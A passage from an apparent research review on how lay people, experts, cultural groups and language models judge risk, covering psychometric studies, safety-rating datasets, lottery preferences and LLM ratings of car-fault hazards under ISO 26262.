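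The gap between lay and expert judgements is therefore partly factual. Two people with identical values can want very different rules for reactors if one expects an accident to cause 100,000 deaths and the other expects 3,300. The comparison is a little unfair to the lay participants, because "prompt" deaths exclude cancers that appear years later and the official figure came from calculations about accidents that had never happened.

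Disasters mattered little for most of the other hazards. When the researchers combined each hazard's expected deaths, in normal and disastrous years, with ratings of dread and lethality, they could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly. Whatever dread adds might seem to be the public's valuation, the $v$ in the cost formula $c = p \times h \times v$.

Sjöberg thinks dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk rather than a cause. A person who believes a nearby plant is likely to kill her will naturally dread it. Her dread rating then mostly repeats her risk rating, and a high correlation between the two doesn't show how much worse she thinks a dreaded death is than an ordinary one. Survey correlations also can't show which came first. A better test would describe two hazards that have the same probability and number of deaths and differ only in a trait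 such as control, then ask people which they would pay more to prevent.

People may also not multiply probability by harm at all. According to Sjöberg, they care most about how bad an accident would be, and its probability hardly matters to them once it is above some quite low threshold. Some opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s said they objected to the risk however small it was. A specification that followed their view would set a cost budget of zero for reactor accidents for any estimate of $p$ above zero.

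Risk ratings also depend on how the question is worded. People usually rate a risk as greater for others than for themselves. The difference is large for smoking and small for nuclear power, so the ranking of hazards can change with whose risk the survey asks about. When a survey doesn't specify, people seem to rate the risk to others. That rating better predicts how much government action people want on dangers such as smoking, but for technological and environmental risks, the risk they see to themselves is the better predictor. A researcher who wants the public's weighting for a safety rule could therefore be misled by asking only how risky something is.

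### How much the psychometric model explains

The researchers got their near-perfect predictions by averaging each group's ratings of a hazard and comparing those averages across hazards. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals, so the remaining pattern is much smoother than any one person's answers. Sjöberg reports that the psychometric model explains about 20% of the variation in individual ratings, well below the 60% or more that its early successes suggested. He also argues that the model left out at least one major factor, the feeling that a technology tampers with nature, and that newness is only weakly related to perceived risk.

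*Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* attributes the gap between such figures to two effects of about equal size. The model does worse without averaging, and also when the aim is to explain why people differ from one another instead of why hazards do. The choice between the high and low figures therefore depends on the purpose. Averages are reasonable for finding out whether the public as a whole weighs reactors more heavily than X-rays, but they give little idea of what a particular warehouse worker would say.

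Trust may explain little of the gap between lay and expert judgements. In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) reports that surveys still find the public more worried than experts about nuclear power and nuclear waste, and less worried about medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas. He lists trust among the factors that affect which risks people accept. Sjöberg estimates that trust in experts and authorities accounts for about 10% of the variation in perceived risk. In his own surveys, the belief that science doesn't have all the answers, a different kind of distrust, was more important. Some residents of two Swedish towns trusted the nuclear industry and its experts well enough but still didn't want a waste repository. If Sjöberg is right, increasing trust in the authorities would do little to close the gap.

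### How good the experts are

The correlation of 0.92 between expert risk ratings and death statistics in *Rating the Risks* comes from only 15 experts. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, doubt that anyone could have real expertise in mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. They also argue that the task put lay people at a disadvantage, because the survey asked them to rate risk without making it clear that accuracy would be judged against death statistics. Lay people who considered whether a risk was controllable or voluntary interpreted the question reasonably, but scored badly for it.

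Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed all nine studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts are more accurate, or even that they judge risk differently. Most of the studies did report differences, with experts usually seeing less risk. However, the early studies had weak methods, and in later ones the groups also differed in social and demographic characteristics that correlate with risk judgements. For example, a gap between mostly male engineers and a mixed public might reflect both profession and sex, and a simple comparison can't separate the two. The groups largely agreed in two of the studies, one comparing lay people with managers who prevent losses in North Sea oil and gas production, and the other comparing students' ratings of politically risky countries with those of professional analysts.

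Only *Rating the Risks* and its follow-up work had compared lay and expert judgements with the true number of deaths. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, therefore tested students and life insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge how likely people are to die. Both groups ranked causes of death in roughly the right order but overestimated how likely they were. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters were better at judging how many times more deaths one cause produced than another, although both groups underestimated the differences. That advantage is useful for a safety specification because weighting one risk against another requires judging a ratio.

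Wright and colleagues attribute the underwriters' poor performance to a lack of feedback. Senior underwriters train junior ones to agree with them, and a bad decision may not be discovered until a customer dies 20 years into a policy. Weather forecasters, by contrast, give probabilities constantly and soon find out whether it rained. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service beat the available statistical methods for some kinds of weather. Experience alone isn't enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but estimate the frequency of particular hands no better than anyone else, presumably because they have no reason to keep track.

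By this argument, an expert risk estimate deserves most confidence where accidents are common and recorded, as with falls and car crashes. Experts on reactor meltdowns get almost no such feedback. British experts in the early 1990s also had little evidence for predicting how many people would catch a fatal disease from cattle with "mad cow disease", and their predictions were poor. Precautions make learning harder still, because a regulator who keeps a dangerous-looking machine out of factories will never find out how many people it would have injured.

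This evidence does not show that lay people estimate the risk of rare accidents better than experts do. Experts can at least estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure records of pumps and valves, though errors in those smaller estimates will carry through to the total. The lay errors about diabetes and floods also remain errors despite the underwriters' modest result, and anyone can correct them by looking up the statistics.

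### Which experts, and what they are responsible for

Experts also seem to have a blind spot, or at least a soft spot, for their own field. According to Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, experts perceive most risks much as the public does, and at about the same level. The exception is a risk that they are responsible for managing, which they rate as drastically smaller. In his earlier studies, nuclear experts rated nuclear power as much less risky than the public did but agreed with the public about radon. Food experts likewise rated some food risks far below the public's level but not the ones that were outside their responsibility. (The result on radon conflicts with Slovic's account, in which most radiation experts worry about it more than the public does.)

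Among the general public, people who know more about a risk rate it much the same as people who know less. This counts against the simplest explanation for experts' low ratings, which is that they know more about their own field, including the precautions. In 1992, Sjöberg suggested another possibility, that people who already think reactors are safe may be more willing to become nuclear engineers. If so, their low ratings came before their training, and asking more nuclear engineers would only repeat the same opinion.

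*Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) compared how three groups of experts judged the risks of nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles and can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. Of the 404 experts surveyed, 180 were scientists and engineers who developed the materials, 121 studied their effects on health and the environment, and 103 worked on risk and regulation for government agencies. Everyone rated 14 situations, such as nanomaterials in cosmetics or in the workplace, from "almost no risk" to "high risk".

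The developers saw the least risk in every situation and the regulators saw the most, with the health and environment researchers in between. The differences were small, and nine of the 14 were statistically significant. The gaps were wider on a more general question. Among the developers, 61% thought the benefits of nanotechnology greatly outweighed its risks, compared with 44% of the health and environment researchers and 28% of the regulators. The regulators were also about twice as likely as the developers to say they didn't know.

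Job title predicted an individual's rating poorly. It explained about 4% of the variation, and its effect disappeared once Beaudrie and colleagues accounted for gender, academic field and similar characteristics. Attitudes explained much more. The best predictor was how risky the person considered ten other things, including vaccines, mobile phones and genetically modified crops. People who wanted more precaution from government, or who thought the dangers of nanomaterials were new and uncertain, also saw more risk. With everything included, the model explained 39% of the variation.

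An expert who worries about mobile phones and vaccines tends to worry about nanoparticles too. This looks rather like lay people's risk perception, since it is hard to see how data on nanoparticles could produce that pattern. Only 23% of the experts and 16% of the developers contacted replied, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The three groups agreed fairly well on which situations were riskier than others. They differed mainly in overall strictness, which in a specification depends more on the budget than on the ratios between costs. An engineer could therefore take an order of priority from any of the groups, but the choice would affect how strict the rules were.

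### AI researchers and the German public

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, ranging from creating many jobs to destroying humanity. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

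| Average rating | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more to happen than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in it. Brauner and colleagues then tested how strongly each person's views of risk and benefit predicted their overall verdict. Benefit counted more than risk in both groups, about three times as much for experts and about twice as much for the public. So the public saw more risk and gave it more weight relative to benefit. This is close to the distinction between beliefs and values, but lay people's ratings were strongly linked. Those who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. Some of the public may have had a good or bad feeling about AI and answered every question accordingly.

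Some disagreements ran in the opposite direction to the averages. The experts saw more risk than the public in AI that knows everything about a person (74.4 against 60.8) and in AI that writes scientific articles on its own (42.0 against 33.6). They saw far less risk in self-driving cars (−11.1 against 36.1). The public therefore rated self-driving cars and AI-written articles as about equally risky, while the experts rated the articles more than 50 points higher than the cars. Unlike the ratings from the 1970s, these scales can't show how many times riskier one thing is than another, but the order alone would change which danger comes first in a specification.

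Some of the gap may have little to do with expertise. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with just under half of the public, and the experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Rowe and Wright criticised older studies for this kind of mismatch. The 119 experts were also a broad group, including 11 who reported only basic knowledge of AI and 51 who called themselves well-informed. Brauner and colleagues describe the differences between the groups as generally small, and point out that brief imaginary scenarios are likely to capture feelings more than careful thought.

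Most of the 71 statements have no equivalent of the death statistics that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, so nobody can work out how much of the gap between lay and expert judgements is due to error, or whose error it is. Self-driving cars are an exception, because crash records can show how often they injure people. But a person could accept those records and still think it worse to be killed by a machine than by a careless driver.

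## How judgements of risk vary between cultures and groups

The survey about AI compared the German public with experts who mostly worked in Germany. Where the two groups agreed, a survey in one country can't show whether they were recognising a fact or sharing a German attitude that people in Shanghai or Lagos would find odd.

A lay weighting of risk is one that non-specialists share and specialists don't. A culturally specific weighting is one that members of one culture share and members of another don't, and specialists can hold it as firmly as anyone else. Suppose researchers ask the public and safety engineers in two countries how many times more a warehouse robot's penalties should charge for a fire than for a trip, and get these invented answers:

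| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 8 | 4 |
| Safety engineers | 4 | 2 |

In both countries the public's ratio is twice the engineers', which is a lay weighting. Both groups' ratios are also twice as high in country A as in country B, which is a cultural weighting. Replacing public opinion with expert opinion would remove the lay weighting but not the cultural one. If a language model wrote a ratio of 4, it would match both the engineers in country A and the public in country B, so a reader couldn't tell from the ratio alone whose judgement it reflected.

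Countries are only a rough guide to where one culture ends and another begins. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, build on a statistical method that finds the groups from people's answers. It assumes that each person belongs to one of several cultures, and that each culture has a shared answer $T_k$ to question $k$. After a transformation that removes the ends of the rating scale, person $i$ answers

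$$x_{ik} = a_i\,(T_k + \epsilon_{ik}) + b_i$$

where $\epsilon_{ik}$ is a random error, smaller for people who know their culture's views well, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ describe how the person uses the scale. Someone who rates everything as very risky simply has a high $b_i$ and doesn't need a culture of their own. That makes the method suitable for comparing risk weightings, since uniformly higher ratings don't change how much one hazard counts against another.

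### Ways of life

The best-known theory of culture and risk is about cultural differences within a country. The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that societies tend to blame sickness, famine and other misfortunes on people who break their rules, and that this blame helps enforce the rules. She sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much control the collective has over individuals, and "grid" is how far rank and role determine what a person may do.

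In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied this scheme to American disputes about pollution and nuclear power. Egalitarians, who have strong group ties and few differences of rank, dislike the inequality that commerce produces. According to Douglas and Wildavsky, they fear environmental disaster partly because it justifies restricting commerce. Individualists resist warnings of disaster because restrictions threaten private business, and people who favour hierarchy resist them because they discredit established authorities.

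Cultural theory implies that culture affects people's beliefs about the probability $p$ and the harm $h$ in the cost formula $c = p \times h \times v$, as well as the value $v$. Accident records would then settle fewer arguments, because people would also disagree about how far to trust the records.

### White men in American surveys

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports a telephone survey of 1,512 Americans in the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated the health risks to the American public from 25 hazards, including nuclear power, smoking, radon and pesticides in food, on a scale from "almost no health risk" to "high health risk". White men gave lower average ratings than white women for all 25 hazards, and lower ratings than nonwhite men for 20 of them. Nonwhite men and nonwhite women differed significantly only on stress.

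The lack of a clear difference in perceived risk between nonwhite men and women counts against the idea that women see more risk for biological reasons, which should apply to women of every race. However, the survey had only 214 nonwhite respondents, compared with 1,275 white ones, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also grouped together Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian respondents, who may not have much in common.

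Flynn and colleagues then looked for the white men who were most responsible for the gap. Starting with the lowest overall score, they removed white men one at a time until the average of those left equalled the average of everyone else in the survey. They removed 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. (A later article, *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, gives the share found in this research as 30%.) The procedure can't show that white men come in two distinct types, since removing enough of the lowest scorers will bring any group with a low average up to the general average. About 15% of the white women and 11% of the nonwhite respondents also scored below the highest of the 246.

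Still, the 246 men differed from the other respondents in ways that bear on who should write safety rules:

| View or characteristic | The 246 white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Trust government and industry to manage technological risks | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Trust the experts and engineers who run and regulate nuclear plants | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| Think society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent | 31.7% | 20.8% |
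| Reject giving local residents the authority to close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4% | 25.1% |
| Have a college or postgraduate degree | 42.7% | 26.3% |
| Are politically conservative | 48.0% | 33.2% |

The effects of sex and race hardly shrank when Flynn and colleagues controlled for education, income, age, politics and several other characteristics. They suggest that white men may see less risk because they create, manage and benefit from so much of it, but acknowledge that their data can't fully test this. Or other groups may see more risk because they face more danger. Nonwhite respondents were about 20 percentage points more likely to report serious environmental health problems where they lived. But the survey asked about risks to the whole American public, so differences in personal exposure shouldn't have affected the ratings directly. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental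 risk* reports the same pattern in "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted industrial stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana, where the gaps again came mostly from white men who were unusually accepting of risk.

The gap also varied by hazard. White men were much less likely than others to call nuclear power plants a high risk, but only slightly less likely to say so of medical X-rays. A specification based on white men's answers would therefore probably give reactors less weight relative to X-rays than one based on other people's answers. Risk professionals in the 1970s differed from the public in the same way, so part of the gap between experts and lay people could have been a gap between white men and others. But expertise doesn't remove the difference between the sexes. Flynn and colleagues cite research in which female physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technologies than male ones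 did.

### Do worldviews explain the pattern?

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, combine these survey findings with cultural theory. They propose that people accept or dismiss evidence of danger in whatever way supports the kind of society they prefer. A man whose standing depends on his role in industry, for example, has a motive to doubt that industry is poisoning people. On this account, the low risk ratings come from white men with hierarchical and individualistic views when someone criticises an activity important to their identity. The team tested the idea on 1,800 people and found that the effects of race and sex on risk perception depended on worldview, in patterns that fit the theory.

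Critics such as Sjöberg object that the questionnaires measure worldviews unreliably and that worldviews explain only a modest share of the differences between individuals. A worldview can matter in a public dispute and still be a poor predictor of what a particular person fears. Some critics also consider the theory circular. If a researcher classifies someone as an egalitarian because she distrusts big business, learning that she also worries about pollution from big business adds little. The attitudes that Flynn and colleagues measured have the same weakness. Disagreeing that technology is destroying nature, as 56.9% of the 246 men did, is close to giving technology a low risk rating.

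When someone chooses a panel of experts, the members' sex, race and politics may affect the panel's risk ratings even if every member is well qualified. A specification based on those ratings may therefore contain a cultural weighting presented as expert judgement.

### Ratings of what AI systems write and draw

The largest recent comparisons between groups concern the output of AI systems. Companies pay people to rate whether a chatbot's answers are safe, and use the ratings to train and test later models. *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, collected unusually many ratings per conversation. In one of its two sets, 104 reliable American raters and a group of in-house safety experts judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations,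 nearly always because the experts were stricter. Of all 350 conversations, 30% were judged unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the majority of raters.

With images, the difference went the other way. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compared trained experts with about 630 raters, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, on roughly 1,000 AI-generated images. For a quarter of the images, most experts chose "safe" but the other raters chose "unsafe". The experts were especially likely to rate images as safe when the others found them biased. These experts specialise in applying a safety policy, so it may be better to think of them as a small culture with written rules than as people who can estimate harm more accurately.

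Ratings also differed by gender and race. On a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe), women rated harm to themselves at 1.08 on average and men at 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and white raters 0.77. The groups' scores overlapped a great deal. The chance that a woman's score would be higher than a man's was about 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When Rastogi and colleagues asked about harm to other people, the gap between Black and white raters shrank from 0.43 to 0.20, and the gap between women and men from 0.23 to 0.09. As in the older surveys of smoking and nuclear power, the size of the disagreement depended on whose risk people were asked to judge.

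### Culture beyond age, gender and ethnicity

Differences between countries could come from the raters' demographics rather than their culture, for instance if the Indian raters in a dataset are mostly young men and the American ones mostly older women. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tried to separate the effects of demographics and culture. They searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets with enough information about the raters' countries and demographics. They then assigned each rater to a cultural zone, using a map that places countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The zones don't always follow geography, and the Philippines, for instance,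 belongs to the Latin American zone.

Their analysis uses a multilevel model, which accounts for the fact that each person rates many items and many people rate each item. For ratings on a numerical scale it is

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_D^{\top} D_i + \beta_C^{\top} C_i + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is how harmful rater $i$ finds item $j$, $D_i$ is the rater's age, gender and (where available) ethnicity, and $C_i$ is the rater's cultural zone. $v_j$ is how bad the item is in general, $u_i$ is how harsh the rater is for reasons not covered by the other terms, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. If culture matters beyond demographics, adding $C_i$ should improve the fit by more than chance would.

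Adding cultural zones to a model that already included demographics improved it in six of the eight datasets, but only slightly. Across all eight, the zones reduced the variance of $u_i$, the variation in harshness that demographics had left unexplained, by an average of 4.64%. One dataset, with a reduction of 18.5%, raised that average. Raters from each culture judged a separate set of images in that dataset, so differences between the images could have been mistaken for differences between the cultures. In the other seven, the reduction never exceeded 7%. For comparison, adding age, gender and ethnicity to a model without them reduced the variance by 5.25% on average, so culture is about as informative as demographics, and neither is very informative about an individual.

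The equation also cannot show how cultures differ in weighing one danger against another, because its cultural term is the same for every item. It can show that one zone's raters are stricter overall, which in a specification would affect the budget, but not that they object more to violence than to blasphemy.

For that, Saakyan and colleagues examined items one by one. They divided the map into quarters and looked for items that exactly one quarter would probably judge unsafe. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries considered it harmful, and all five from traditional, self-expressive ones did. For each quarter $q$, they estimated the probability $H_q$ that a majority of people there would find the item unsafe, and then computed

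$$S_q = H_q \prod_{q' \neq q} (1 - H_{q'})$$

This is the probability that quarter $q$ is the only one to object, assuming the estimates are independent. With only the two groups above, $H$ is about 0.98 for the traditional quarter and 0.002 for the secular one, so $S$ is about 0.98.

Roughly 10% of items had an $S$ above 0.5 for exactly one quarter. A company that recruited nobody from that quarter would probably mark those items as safe. The share falls to about 3% with a cut-off of 0.7 and 0.4% with a cut-off of 0.9. Some items were presumably flagged by chance, because with five raters from each of two quarters, four objections from one and two from the other are enough to flag an item. Differences in overall strictness explain some of the others. In three of the datasets, most of the flagged items drew objections only from the traditional, survival-oriented quarter. But the largest dataset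 also had 126 items that only the secular, self-expressive quarter found unsafe, and differences in overall strictness wouldn't produce disagreements in both directions.

### Language models as stand-in raters

Recruiting people from every quarter of the map is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could replace them. They trained two small models on human ratings and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to simulate raters from each quarter. The models had to predict which quarters' raters would find an item unsafe. The baseline was a rule that always answers "unsafe". The models beat it on two datasets but not consistently on the third, the only one with ratings from all four quarters.

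A country's average values may be a poor guide to how its people will react to a particular comment. Some disagreements fit the map well, such as the one over the comment about the Church, but Saakyan and colleagues couldn't readily explain others. All four models were small, and the prompted ones ran at a low reasoning setting, so the strongest current models might do better. The trained models were somewhat more useful for picking out items that people should check. When half the items were culturally sensitive and half were ones that every quarter considered safe, the better model scored 0.72 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything.

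These results transfer only in part to robots, cars and food. If a comment offends the people who read it, the offence is itself the harm, and no accident record could show that they are wrong. A fall from a ladder injures people whatever their culture, so when two cultures rate ladders differently, one of them may be mistaken about the facts. The values on the map, such as reverence for religion and tolerance of minorities, also seem much more relevant to offensive text than to ladders. It is reasonable to expect culture to affect ratings of physical dangers too, and a homogeneous group of raters to miss some of what others object to, but there is no similar reason to expect the 10% figure to hold for physical dangers.

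### Lotteries in four cities

A different kind of evidence comes from choices between gambles. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used lottery surveys from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to choose as that person would. From the choices they estimated a number $r$, using the utility function

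$$U(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

where $x$ is the prize. An $r$ of zero means that a person cares only about the average prize, and a higher $r$ means more aversion to risk.

| City | People surveyed | People's $r$ | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

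The models were more risk-averse than the people in every case except when o1-mini imitated people in Hong Kong. One of the Hong Kong lotteries offered an even chance of 50 or 2,000, worth 1,025 on average. Based on the $r$ estimated for the people there, a person would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed payment of about 470. The equivalent payment is about 130 using GPT-4o's $r$ and about 660 using o1-mini's.

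Song and colleagues wrote those prompts in English. When they translated the prompts into Chinese for Hong Kong and Nanjing, all four estimates moved further from the human ones. Most of the changes were small, but GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951. The researchers suspect that the models learned mainly from English text and missed cultural cues in Chinese.

The human figures are weak evidence about national cultures. The Dhaka participants were male taxi drivers with little formal education, while most people in the Nanjing sample had degrees, and the prizes differed from city to city. The largest gap is between Hong Kong and Nanjing, two Chinese cities. The lotteries also involved winning money, and someone who gambles freely with small prizes may be very cautious about fires. Both models date from 2024. The comparison is most useful as a warning that telling a model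 where someone lives doesn't ensure it will reproduce that person's attitude to risk.

### The country a model assumes

Prompts often don't specify which country the model is being used in. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about matters such as taxation, labour protection and unemployment insurance that did not mention a country. They gave the prompts to four American and three Chinese models, in English and in Chinese, and recorded whose laws and institutions each of the 2,520 answers relied on.

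Without further instructions, many answers compared several countries or stayed general. The rest tended to use the framework of a country that matched the language of the question. American models used a Chinese framework for 42.9% of the prompts in Chinese and almost none of those in English. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers in English relied on American institutions and 53.3% of those in Chinese relied on China's. The developer's nationality mattered much less than the language. When told to give a single answer, the Chinese models used an American framework for 81.1% of the English prompts.

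The single-answer condition is probably the closest to what happens when a model writes a safety specification, because the model has to put one number in a line of code and can't explain, as it could in an essay, that the rules vary by country.

Suppose an engineer at a delivery company in Sydney asks a model, in English, for code that stops a van from starting if the driver has drunk too much, but doesn't mention Australia. The legal limit is 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood in most American states and 0.05 for most drivers in Australia, while penalties in China begin at 0.02. If the model assumes American law, the van will start for a driver at 0.06, who is over the Australian limit. If she had asked in Chinese, the code might have used 0.02 and stopped a driver at 0.03, who can legally drive in Australia. It might equally have used 0.08, the level above which China treats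 drink-driving as a crime rather than a lesser offence.

A given amount of alcohol impairs drivers in much the same way in all three countries, so biology can't explain a fourfold difference in limits. Legislators may have disagreed about how much inconvenience to drivers is justified to save a life. They may also have expected the police to test drivers more or less often, and the courts to punish them more or less severely. A legal limit is therefore only indirect evidence of how a country's people weigh the danger, and a model that copies the limit hasn't necessarily copied their judgement.

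Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask for the user's location, or at least state which country's rules it is assuming. That would be enough for the van, because the model could look up the Australian limit. But no country's law sets the penalty that a warehouse robot's training code should assign to a fire, so the engineer could name her country and still get a number that reflects the view of nobody there.

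## What is known about the risk judgements of language models

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, and its developers then adjust it using people's ratings and other feedback. Either stage could lead it to treat some dangers as worse than others, which could explain a penalty for fire that reflects no one's view in the engineer's country. Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how dread or culture affects the penalties a model writes. But researchers have asked models to rate car faults, suppliers' computer security, household products and the chance of human extinction, and have compared the answers with those of experts or the public.

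### The public's sense of risk in ordinary text

A model can learn the public's sense of risk from text only if the text contains it, and Bhatia (2019) found in *Predicting Risk Perception* that it does. The method uses word vectors, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words after processing a very large amount of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "arson" should be closer to "burglary" than to "knitting". Bhatia fitted a statistical model that predicts people's risk ratings from these vectors, and it could also predict ratings for hazards not used in the fitting.

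Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, did this on a larger scale. Their dataset, the Basel Risk Norms, covers 1,004 hazards, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. About 1,500 people rated how risky the hazards were, each taking 100 of them, which gives roughly 150 ratings per hazard. Another 2,360 people rated the hazards on nine traits from the psychometric tradition, such as dread, fatality and newness. The researchers then tested how well different kinds of information predicted the average risk ratings of hazards they had left out of the fitting:

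| Information used | Variation in average risk ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Ratings of the nine traits | 81.8% |
| Free-association vectors | 74.9% |
| Text vectors (GloVe) | 71.9% |
| Text vectors (Word2Vec) | 71.8% |
| Text vectors (BERT) | 67.7% |
| GloVe and free association together | 79.4% |
| The nine traits and free association together | 91.0% |

The free-association vectors are built from the first words people thought of when given a cue. The vectors built from ordinary text predict risk ratings almost as well as a survey about nine traits, including dread and fatality, does. Word2Vec was trained on about 100 billion words of news, and news is also a likely source of the public's errors about causes of death.

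Some of this success may have been easy to achieve, because the list includes many things that hardly anyone considers dangerous, and telling those apart from obvious dangers would explain much of the variation. The figures also describe group averages rather than individual judgements. All the participants were native English speakers, so the vectors may be worse at predicting what people fear in Dhaka or Nanjing.

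The two classic factors, dread and unknown risk, only partly reappeared. Hussain and colleagues looked for the dimensions behind the nine traits and found that the first closely matched dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second, which was expected to be unknown risk, explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Some of the traits that belong to unknown risk, such as newness, were at least as closely related to the first dimension. A researcher looking for the public's perceptions in a model's ratings therefore has little reason to expect two clear factors, since they did not emerge from people's perceptions of a thousand hazards.

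None of this shows that a language model uses the public's sense of risk when it writes a penalty. Hussain and colleagues gave their statistical model human ratings of about 900 hazards at a time, and from these it learned which numbers in the vectors to rely on. An engineer who asks for penalty code supplies no such ratings. The same text also contains accident statistics and engineering reports, and a similar exercise might recover expert estimates from it just as well. The only way to find out what a model does with this mixture is to look at its answers.

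### Car faults and a fixed rulebook

Carmakers rate hazards by a common procedure, so their records are a good place to check a model's judgement. The procedure comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers imagine a malfunction happening in a particular situation and give it three ratings. Severity is how badly it could injure people. Exposure is how often cars are in that situation. Controllability is how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm, with a higher number meaning they have less chance of avoiding it.

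A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, which determines how strictly the carmaker must design and test the system. Severity goes up to 3, exposure to 4 and controllability to 3. If none of them is zero, the level depends on their sum. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For anything lower, ordinary quality control is enough.

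In the cost formula $c = p \times h \times v$, exposure and controllability are part of the probability $p$, and severity is the harm $h$. The table replaces the value $v$ and is the same for everyone who follows the standard. If a model and an engineer arrive at different levels, the difference in principle comes from how they judged the facts or from a misapplied definition, not from how much they think a life is worth.

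*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a set of 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had rated in real car projects, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Every case involves the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, but the road, the weather, the speeds and the people nearby vary. Each prompt included three other cases with the engineers' answers as examples.

With these examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. None scored above 0.2 for describing how the accident would happen in that particular scene, because the descriptions tended to be plausible but generic. The ratings were also poor. On the final safety level, the best model, GPT-5.5, had a macro-F1 of 0.261. This measure scores each level by how many of the true cases the model finds and how many of its answers are right, then averages the levels equally, so a model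 can't do well by always giving the most common answer. GPT-5.5 agreed with the engineers' final level in 41.5% of cases. Two engineers who independently checked the reference ratings and descriptions agreed on about 90% of them.

Some errors overstated the risk and others understated it. In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h at a junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers gave it the top ratings for exposure and severity but a 1 for controllability, for a total of 8 and level B. A model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but a 3 for controllability, which raised the level to D. Even at a steady 40 km/h, the car would take about three seconds to cover the distance, and it is already braking, so the driver has a realistic chance of stopping. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model based its rating on how bad a collision would be and did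 not account for the chance of avoiding it.

Across all nine models, though, the more worrying mistake was to dismiss a hazard altogether. The models rated 14.9% of the cases the engineers had put at level A, B or C as needing no special safety level. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering raised this share to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the dataset, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Overall accuracy can hide this increase in dismissed hazards. One Qwen model's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 53.3% when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it answered "no special level" more often and many cases in the set need none.

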